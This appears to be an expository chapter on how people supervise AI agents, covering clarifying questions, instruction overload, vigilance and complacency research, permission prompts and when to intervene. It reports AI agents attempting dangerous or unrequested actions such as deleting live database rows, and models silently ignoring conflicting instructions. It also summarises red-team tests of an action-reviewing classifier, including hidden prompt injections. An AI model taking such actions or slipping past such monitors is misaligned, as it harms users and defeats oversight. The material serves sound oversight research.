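Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask when they need to. They planted 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database-query tasks, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person, who supplied the missing detail if the question was relevant. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

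| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, more than any other model. In programming, no model asked about more than 36 per cent. Each task had three to five gaps, and missing one was usually enough to fail, so even models that asked about many of the gaps rarely succeeded. Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the test severe by choosing gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess.

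Asking about everything would be no better, since the supervisor would spend her day answering. Their score for asking therefore combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions that cover 80 per cent of the gaps, but only 8 per cent of the questions are relevant, its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or about 15 per cent.

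The best time to ask depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of tasks, agents allowed three attempts succeeded 80 per cent of the time if they knew the goal from the start and 40 per cent if they never learned it. The success rate was 78 per cent when they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50 per cent when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning the goal no longer helped.

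A missing data source mattered less, and the benefit of supplying it faded more slowly. Agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time when they learned the source a tenth of the way through, 36 per cent when they learned it halfway, and 33 per cent when they never learned it. The rate was only 25 per cent when they learned it nine tenths of the way through, so very late information may be worse than none, though some of these averages come from very few cases.

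An agent can't ask every useful question at the start, because many gaps in an instruction appear only once it has looked around. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task without access to the database, it asked about only 11 per cent of the gaps. A supervisor should therefore settle the goal before work begins and expect questions about details after the agent has explored. For the shop's database, the agent could ask these questions before or during the rehearsal, when a wrong assumption can do little harm.

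Models do not keep to such a schedule by themselves. In 300 sessions where asking was optional, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came, on average, about halfway through. These models already have successors, and training can apparently make models better at asking. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask, which questioned 85.6 per cent of vague requests and correctly decided whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, including requests that were already complete.

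### Why not write everything down?

Each requirement a developer states gives the model another chance to fail, so stating every requirement may not make up for agents that guess badly and ask too little. If a model follows any single rule 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all of 10 rules about 60 per cent of the time and all of 20 rules about 36 per cent of the time.

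*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time on average, but followed all eight together only 5.7 per cent of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below half at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

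These rules are much fussier than "do not delete the old database". Yang and colleagues used more ordinary requirements. Models followed single requirements 98.7 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 per cent when an instruction stated 19 at once. Newer models also fail on very long lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, no response followed all of them.

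Instructions for real agents can be long enough for this to matter. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such a job into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

Researchers disagree about why extra rules cause trouble. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the decline to tension between instructions. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of one another. But she had removed combinations of rules that no response could satisfy, so her result doesn't rule out conflict as a cause of failure in real instructions, where nobody has removed such combinations.

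When instructions conflict, the user may get no warning. Laddha and colleagues collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When one message contained two conflicting lines, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23 to 63 per cent did. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92 per cent of the replies mentioned or hedged about the conflict. Suppose the developer writes "keep the shop open" near the top of a message and "take the shop offline at 23:00" further down. A model like these would probably keep the shop open and not mention the other line.

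The largest commercial models may handle conflicts better, but they are still unreliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models 853 tasks with conflicting instructions at up to 12 levels of priority. Leading models resolved the conflicts correctly only about 40 per cent of the time.

### Robots that take instructions in words

A robot can also accept a written request. A vision-language-action model turns the request and camera images into movements rather than commands for a computer. Engineers train the model on demonstrations, as they would for the peg task, but here each demonstration comes with a written instruction stating the goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026).

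*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model from Physical Intelligence. The larger part of the model comes from a system already trained on pictures and text, and a smaller part generates the movements. The model takes the current camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a request such as "open the fridge door", and produces a short sequence of movements. A second model can draw a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, which helps because the request does not specify how to grip the handle.

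The company tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of the 14 trials, the robot received a series of three to six instructions, and the new model followed considerably more of them than its two predecessors. It also handled unusual requests better, such as picking up "an object I would use to eat soup".

In a harder test, the instruction contradicted the training data, in which robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, the earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. A robot that ignores the instruction in this way is also guessing, but from habit, even though the instruction may have been clear.

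This weakness is widespread. *APT* (2026) reports that in benchmark studies, most such models treat an instruction as a label for a familiar task rather than as a description. They do well on instructions from their training, but their success rates fall sharply with new objects, skills or combinations. *VLA^2* (2025) reports a similar drop with unfamiliar objects in simulation, and recovers part of the loss by letting the robot look up what an object is. Physical Intelligence's results are more encouraging, but the company tested its own product and acknowledges that, with so much training data, it is hard to say how new any instruction is.

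### Does ordinary language remove the need for teaching skill?

When instructions are written in ordinary language, the supervisor no longer needs to know the machine's notation. The clearest case is a robot that Ai and colleagues taught to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by talking it through the steps. They then used records of such coaching to train a model that gives the step-by-step instructions itself. On several new tasks, the robot did nearly as well with this model as with a live coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements with a joystick.

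Ordinary language also makes some careful writing unnecessary. Yang and colleagues took requirements from developers' existing instructions and found that models met 65.2 per cent of them without being told. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as people in them.

Deciding what to say still takes skill. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models did far better on the same tasks when the instruction was complete, and a supervisor can write a complete instruction only if she understands the job. She also has to decide what to leave out. When Yang and colleagues had a program choose which requirements to state, performance rose by 3.8 per cent and the instructions became more than 40 per cent shorter. The best choice depends on what the model does without being told, so the developer may have to revise it when the model changes.

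A supervisor who doesn't know every requirement can still improve her instruction by telling the agent how to treat it. Liu and colleagues compared agents told to take the request as complete with agents told to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. The agents told to investigate met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. The developer's request for a list of accounts applies the same idea to one specific gap.

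These experiments varied the instruction or the model, not the person writing the instruction. They show that a better instruction can make a large difference, but not how much practice someone needs to write one. Anthropic's finding that novices at a task succeed less often comes closer to answering that, but its ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. A direct test would give the same job and the same agent to people with different amounts of practice in instructing agents, after checking that they understood the job equally well.

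## How well can people monitor a machine that is usually right?

Even a careful instruction leaves gaps, so the supervisor has to notice when an agent fills one badly. People do this poorly when the machine rarely goes wrong. They miss more faults the longer they watch, and they can miss many from early on if they have other work to do. In a large test with a coding agent, people approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands.

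### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Despite their training and motivation, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter.

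Mackworth published his first results in 1948. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the pointer moved once a second and made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, so roughly one step in 150 was a signal. A watch usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, then more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decrement was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

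*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports results from three laboratories. Even at the start, watchers detected only between about 67 and 85 per cent of signals, and by the end they detected between about 50 and 75 per cent.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect, so a warning to "check every command carefully" may not help a developer much either.

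People also detect more signals when the display shows them often, for longer and at regular intervals. They detect fewer when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An agent's log is bad in most of these respects, because its lines arrive quickly and irregularly, and a dangerous one may be on screen for only a second. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, though, the developer can scroll back.

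The supervisor's performance is less certain to decline in the same way. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, watchers' performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they still missed many signals. In other experiments, more complex displays made the decline worse.

### Why do watchers miss more?

Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognizing them, or she may need more evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, the occasions when she reports a signal that isn't there. Her sensitivity, written d′, is:

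d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a watcher at first detects 80 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless events. Her sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. An hour later she detects only 60 per cent of signals. If her false alarms have dropped to 3.1 per cent, her sensitivity is still 2.12, and she has only become more reluctant to press the button. If her false alarms are still at 10 per cent, her sensitivity has fallen to 1.53, and she has become worse at telling signals from harmless events.

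Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when one pair of experimenters attributed it to reluctance to report signals and another pair to lower sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that reluctance is often the cause, perhaps because watchers learn how rare the signals are, and that sensitivity falls only in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* gives more weight to another possibility, that watchers may stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream. During these lapses they report neither real signals nor false ones, so the totals look much like the result of a mixture of the other two causes. If a developer misses errors because she has stopped reading her agent's log, a clearer display would not help her.

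### Complacency

Mackworth's watchers only had to watch, but most supervisors also have other work, which changes the problem. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervising an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

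Each gauge's pointer sometimes drifted off centre. The automatic system usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the system's reliability was constant, with either 14 faults (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent) caught in every block. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

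The two groups started out about equal. After the fourth block, participants using a system with changing reliability detected more than 80 per cent of the faults it had missed, while detection stayed low among those whose system had constant reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning a lack of watchfulness that comes from assuming, without good reason, that all is well. The constant-reliability group did no better at the other two tasks, so they had not simply shifted their effort there. The experimenters switched the automatic system off without warning for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

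The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People monitored badly even when the system caught barely more than half of the faults, as long as it did so steadily. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a supervisor can get used to almost any machine whose behaviour does not change.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were much worse at monitoring the automation if its reliability was constant than if it varied. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases. They could evidently see the failures, and missed them because other work competed for their attention. A developer who answers email while her agent runs is in much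 the same position.

"Complacency" also implies that these people looked less often than they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests this by calculating the best way to divide attention in such a simulation. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. They did miss faults, but the model makes it less certain that carelessness was the cause.

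### How often should a supervisor look?

In 1970 Sheridan worked out a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at the machine. Each look takes time, but the longer she waits, the less she knows about its current state. The best interval balances these two disadvantages.

In this example with invented numbers, the developer checks her agent every *T* hours, and each check takes 2 minutes. The agent makes an error once every ten hours on average, or 0.1 errors an hour. It keeps building on the error until she notices, and each hour of this creates 60 minutes of rework.

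1. Looking costs 2/*T* minutes per hour, since she looks 1/*T* times an hour.
2. An error can happen at any point between two looks, so on average it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours.
3. Rework therefore costs 0.1 × *T*/2 × 60, or 3*T* minutes per hour.
4. The total is 2/*T* + 3*T*.

The total is lowest when its slope is zero, so 2/*T*² = 3. *T* is therefore the square root of 2/3, which is 0.82 hours, or about 49 minutes.

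| Time between looks | Looking, minutes per hour | Rework, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8.0 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 49 minutes | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.9 |
| 80 minutes | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

She doesn't need to be exact, because any interval from 30 to 80 minutes loses her at most about half a minute more per hour than the best one. The best interval also grows more slowly than reliability. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, she should wait only twice as long between looks.

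The calculation assumes that she notices any error whenever she looks. If she misses an error half the time, it goes unnoticed three times as long on average, and the total becomes 2/*T* + 9*T*. She should then look every 28 minutes, and the total still rises to 8.5 minutes per hour. A supervisor who often misses errors should therefore look more often, although someone who keeps finding nothing is likely to look less.

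People sometimes look more often than they should. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal and decided when to look at it. Their score included penalties for each look and for inaccurate predictions. They tended to avoid long waits even when a long wait was the best choice. Deciding when to look was part of their task, whereas the participants with the gauges had two other tasks to keep up with.

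### Harm that cannot be undone

The calculation works only if checking earlier reduces the loss. When an agent copies orders in the wrong format, the developer loses less by noticing after ten minutes than after an hour. When it deletes the only copy of the orders, the whole loss occurs at once, so checking a minute later is no better than checking the next day.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake like this once in 1,000 hours, and the shop loses 100 hours of work. The average loss is 6 minutes per hour, which is more than the 4.9-minute total in the example above and does not depend on *T*. If these were the only errors, the total would be 2/*T* + 6, which is lowest if she never looks, because looking afterwards cannot bring the orders back. She needs a check before the action.

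*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to decide when an AI agent needs human approval. Designers sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, then write rules to block an action, allow it or ask a person first, like those in Claude Code. The sorting has to be accurate because too many prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex, and too few let irreversible damage through.

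Approval can also fail because the prompt is hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that the user's part in approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

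### What do people do with permission prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the most detailed data so far. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

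Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this. If only one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent. We could infer inattention from the rate only if we also knew how many prompts were dangerous.

Users reject plans more often, turning down 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval. Plans appear less often than prompts and describe the work in terms of the user's own goals, and users may have good reasons to want a different plan. But plans probably also need changing more often than individual commands do, so the gap between 39 and 3 per cent doesn't measure attention alone.

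### A test with one dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but weren't told which behaviour it measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

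The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, and it stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
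| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers were a poor backup because they stopped only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it caught.

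Even 89.6 per cent may be too high an estimate for real use, because these testers had no classifier to rely on. A person who knows that a classifier is checking every command may pay less attention. The classifier's 89 per cent is close to the 87.5 per cent reliability of the better gauge system in the complacency experiment, where people with other tasks overlooked many of the faults that the system missed.

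Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This resembles a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning. Even if breaks fully restored their attention, testers would still miss most dangerous commands, because they missed about 83 per cent early in a session.

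### How far do these results apply?

Anthropic was testing its own product, chose the commands, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. A classifier can stop every dangerous command by stopping all commands, so a fair comparison also needs false alarm rates. Anthropic reports none for the testers or the classifier in this test.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, or about 40. So the high detection rate probably does not come from blocking everything.

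A more serious difficulty is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. A developer responsible for her own shop's orders would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the dangerous commands were obvious and should have been easier to catch than the mistakes agents usually make. The 13.6 per cent therefore shows how badly people can perform when they see prompt after prompt with little at stake, but it is not a good estimate for a developer who knows her system and reads each command.

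The earlier article provides some evidence in favour of careful human review. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Staff had refused some at the time, and others came to light later. The classifier missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) knows that she has not given permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who already checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

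Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

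This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review sensitive operations themselves, more of the manual sessions will involve systems where a mistake does serious damage, so manual approval will look worse even if it is just as safe. The model may also have graded some sessions wrongly, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into records of coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the share of these actions it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded even with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to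 stop. The same tests were more informative about automatic checking in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8 per cent when a second model checked its actions.

### Independent studies of approval

Researchers outside the AI companies have begun to study how people approve agents' actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, an agent might copy the shop's customer list to a shared folder and later make that folder public. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four versions of the approval screen. Two versions contained identical facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions in chronological order and the other linked them to show their combined effect. Any difference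 between these two groups would come from how the screen organized the facts. The volunteers judged both legitimate and unsafe requests, so the study can also detect false alarms.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements: users review every action, a model decides which actions need approval, or users write rules beforehand. Of the 18 actions in the study, 7 went beyond the assigned task. The model passed all 7 to the user, along with 3 that the task required, and allowed the other 8. Compared with reviewing every action, this cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share that users should have refused from 39 to 70 per cent.

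Participants in the experiment saw an overreaching action every two or three prompts. Research on vigilance suggests that this frequency should help them, because people detect more signals when signals are common. It also makes the experiment easier than ordinary work, where Claude Code users refuse only about one prompt in 33 and so have less reason to keep reading.

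## When should a supervisor step in, and what happens then?

A developer who notices something odd in her agent's log has to decide whether to step in and how far to go, from pausing the agent for a minute to finishing the job herself. If she steps in too readily, she interrupts good work, but if she waits, the shop may lose orders.

### Pausing, redirecting, taking over and undoing

A supervisor can intervene in an AI agent's work in four main ways.

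| Form | What the developer does in the database move | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the agent between two batches and leaves everything as it is | A safe point at which to stop |
| Redirecting | Tells it to keep the old table and free space elsewhere | A correct idea of what it should do instead |
| Taking over | Copies the remaining orders herself | Knowledge of what the agent has already done, and the skill to finish |
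| Undoing | Restores the new database from a copy made at 23:00 | A good copy, and no effects outside the database |

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also count slower measures as intervention, such as passing a decision to someone more senior or retraining the system. They point out that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that action is needed and has enough control to take it.

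Some products don't give her that control. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet offered users no way to get involved once a task had started. Only five of the 30 had a "watch mode", which lets users follow critical actions live.

Undoing has the strictest limits. Restoring the database from a backup won't recall 300 confirmation emails that the agent has sent to customers, and it may also erase good work, such as orders placed since the backup was made. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. They found a clear account of how the agent uses tools in 40, but of how to recover from a wrong action in only 2. Developers may have recovery tools that they don't describe in public.

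Few actions seem to be impossible to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions to be irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

### How sure should she be before she stops a run?

Let *p* be the probability that a run is faulty, *C* the loss from stopping a sound run, and *L* the loss from letting a faulty one continue. *C* covers the time to stop the agent, check its work and start it again. *L* covers only the loss that stopping now would prevent, so it leaves out damage already done.

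1. If she stops the run, she loses *C* only when it was sound. Her average loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
2. If she lets it continue, she loses *L* only when it is faulty. Her average loss is *p* × *L*.
3. Stopping is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.
4. Rearranging this gives *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If an unnecessary stop wastes 10 minutes of the developer's time and an uncorrected fault wastes 190, she should stop the agent when the probability of a fault is above 10 ÷ (10 + 190), or 5 per cent. She should therefore stop it even when she is 94 per cent sure that nothing is wrong. If the fault would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and if it would waste 990, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

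With a 5 per cent threshold, many correct decisions to stop will look like mistakes afterwards. If a supervisor stops 20 runs that each have just over a 5 per cent chance of a fault, about 19 will turn out to be sound. A manager who criticizes her for those 19 will teach her to wait too long.

She also has to estimate *p*, which is harder than applying the formula. Suppose that 2 per cent of runs go wrong at this stage, and that an odd warning appears in 60 per cent of faulty runs and 10 per cent of sound ones. In 1,000 runs, 12 faulty and 98 sound runs will show the warning. When she sees it, the probability of a fault is 12 ÷ 110, or about 11 per cent. The warning is probably harmless, but she should still stop.

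She can often do better by pausing to look first. Suppose looking takes 2 minutes and always reveals whether the run is faulty. Looking is then better than letting the agent continue once *p* exceeds 2 ÷ 190, or about 1 per cent. It is better than stopping outright as long as *p* is below 80 per cent, because stopping wastes 10 minutes whenever the run is sound.

This wide range depends on her ability to recognize a fault. If she misses half of the faults when she looks, pausing to look is the best choice only between about 2 and 8 per cent. Above that, she should stop the run without first reading the log.

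### Why is it hard to take over?

The most demanding form of intervention is doing the machine's work by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants such as chemical works, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes this harder. The plants' designers automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest, which usually included handling emergencies.

Stepping in is difficult partly because unused skills decay. An experienced operator changing a plant's output makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. She may then be unable to tell whether the output is swinging because of a fault or her own clumsy corrections. She also usually takes over when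 something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than normal operation requires.

Knowledge decays too, because people recall more easily what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would never have had that practice. Programmers who have always had an agent to write their code could lack practice in the same way.

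The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have time to do this and must act on very little information.

Psychologists call this current picture situation awareness. Endsley defines it as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The developer might see that the agent has copied 40,000 orders, understand that these are only the oldest ones, and predict that the agent won't finish by midnight. If she knew only how many orders had been copied, she would have no reason to act.

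Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it decided more slowly, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much control a person had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

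If that is right, reading an agent's log prepares a supervisor poorly for taking over from the agent, because reading is passive. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved by dividing the task between her and the machine. For instance, the developer could choose the order of the batches while the agent copies them. She would know more about the state of the move but have less time for anything else.

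Taking back control takes time, even in a task as familiar as driving. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver whose car has been largely driving itself needs about 15 seconds to take charge again, and up to 40 to steady it fully. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds and about 1.1 kilometres in 40.

A developer can usually pause the agent while she works out what is going on. The crew of an aircraft can't stop it in flight, and Bainbridge gave this as an example of a process that has to be stabilized instead of shut down. When shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. Operators can also shut a process down by hand if they can leave it alone for several minutes while they think. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response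 reliable and the possible harm is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

For slower failures, Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either controlling the plant by hand for part of each shift or using a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. Operators who often have to step in get this practice from their normal work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

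An organization can measure whether its people are ready to take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long a person takes to acknowledge the agent's request for help, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose the agent asks for help at 23:20, the developer replies at 23:22, and she understands the state of both databases at 23:34. A record of only her reply would show a 2-minute delay, but she couldn't do anything useful until 14 minutes after the request.

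### Air-defence crews

For some crews, even a few seconds matter. A US Army Research Laboratory report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), describes how air-defence operators became supervisors. Early crews aimed guns at whatever threatened them. Crews of the Patriot missile system, which the army introduced in the early 1980s, can let the computer choose and fire at targets while they monitor it.

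In both Gulf wars, Patriots in automatic mode successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles. But Patriots also fired on friendly forces, especially in the war that began in 2003. Hawley and colleagues consider the number of these attacks unacceptable and attribute them to misclassified tracks, which are the system's records of individual moving objects. A misclassified track can make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy missile.

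The error began in the machine, so it would be unfair to blame these attacks on supervision alone. To prevent one, a crew would have had to doubt the classification and take back control before the missile left the launcher. Yet the army had automated these decisions partly because incoming threats had become too fast for people. Bainbridge saw the same contradiction in process plants, where managers gave operators what she called the "impossible task" of checking decisions that a computer made faster, and with more information, than any person could.

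The stopping formula doesn't make the crew's decision easy either. Stopping an attack on a real missile may lead to deaths on the ground, while allowing an attack on a friendly aircraft may kill the people aboard. If the two losses are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the crew should stop the attack only if the target is more likely to be friendly than hostile. A crew that had not been following the track would have little basis for that judgment.

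Hawley and colleagues identify loss of situation awareness and skill decay as two general problems for operators who become supervisors. They also use Sheridan's distinction between shared control, where the person and the computer control different parts of the task at the same time, and traded control, where one hands the task to the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode is trading control, and for Sheridan the main question is when to hand it over and when to take it back.

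### Trust and self-confidence

People don't decide when to step in by calculating probabilities. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to how much the operators valued their skill, including the assurance that they could take over if necessary.

Neville Moray studied such choices with Bonnie Muir and John Lee. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which people supervised a simulated process plant. The participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. People used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

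Lee and Moray showed in 1994 that people's choice between automatic and manual control depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could switch parts of it between the two modes. They tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was greater. They also had some bias towards manual control.

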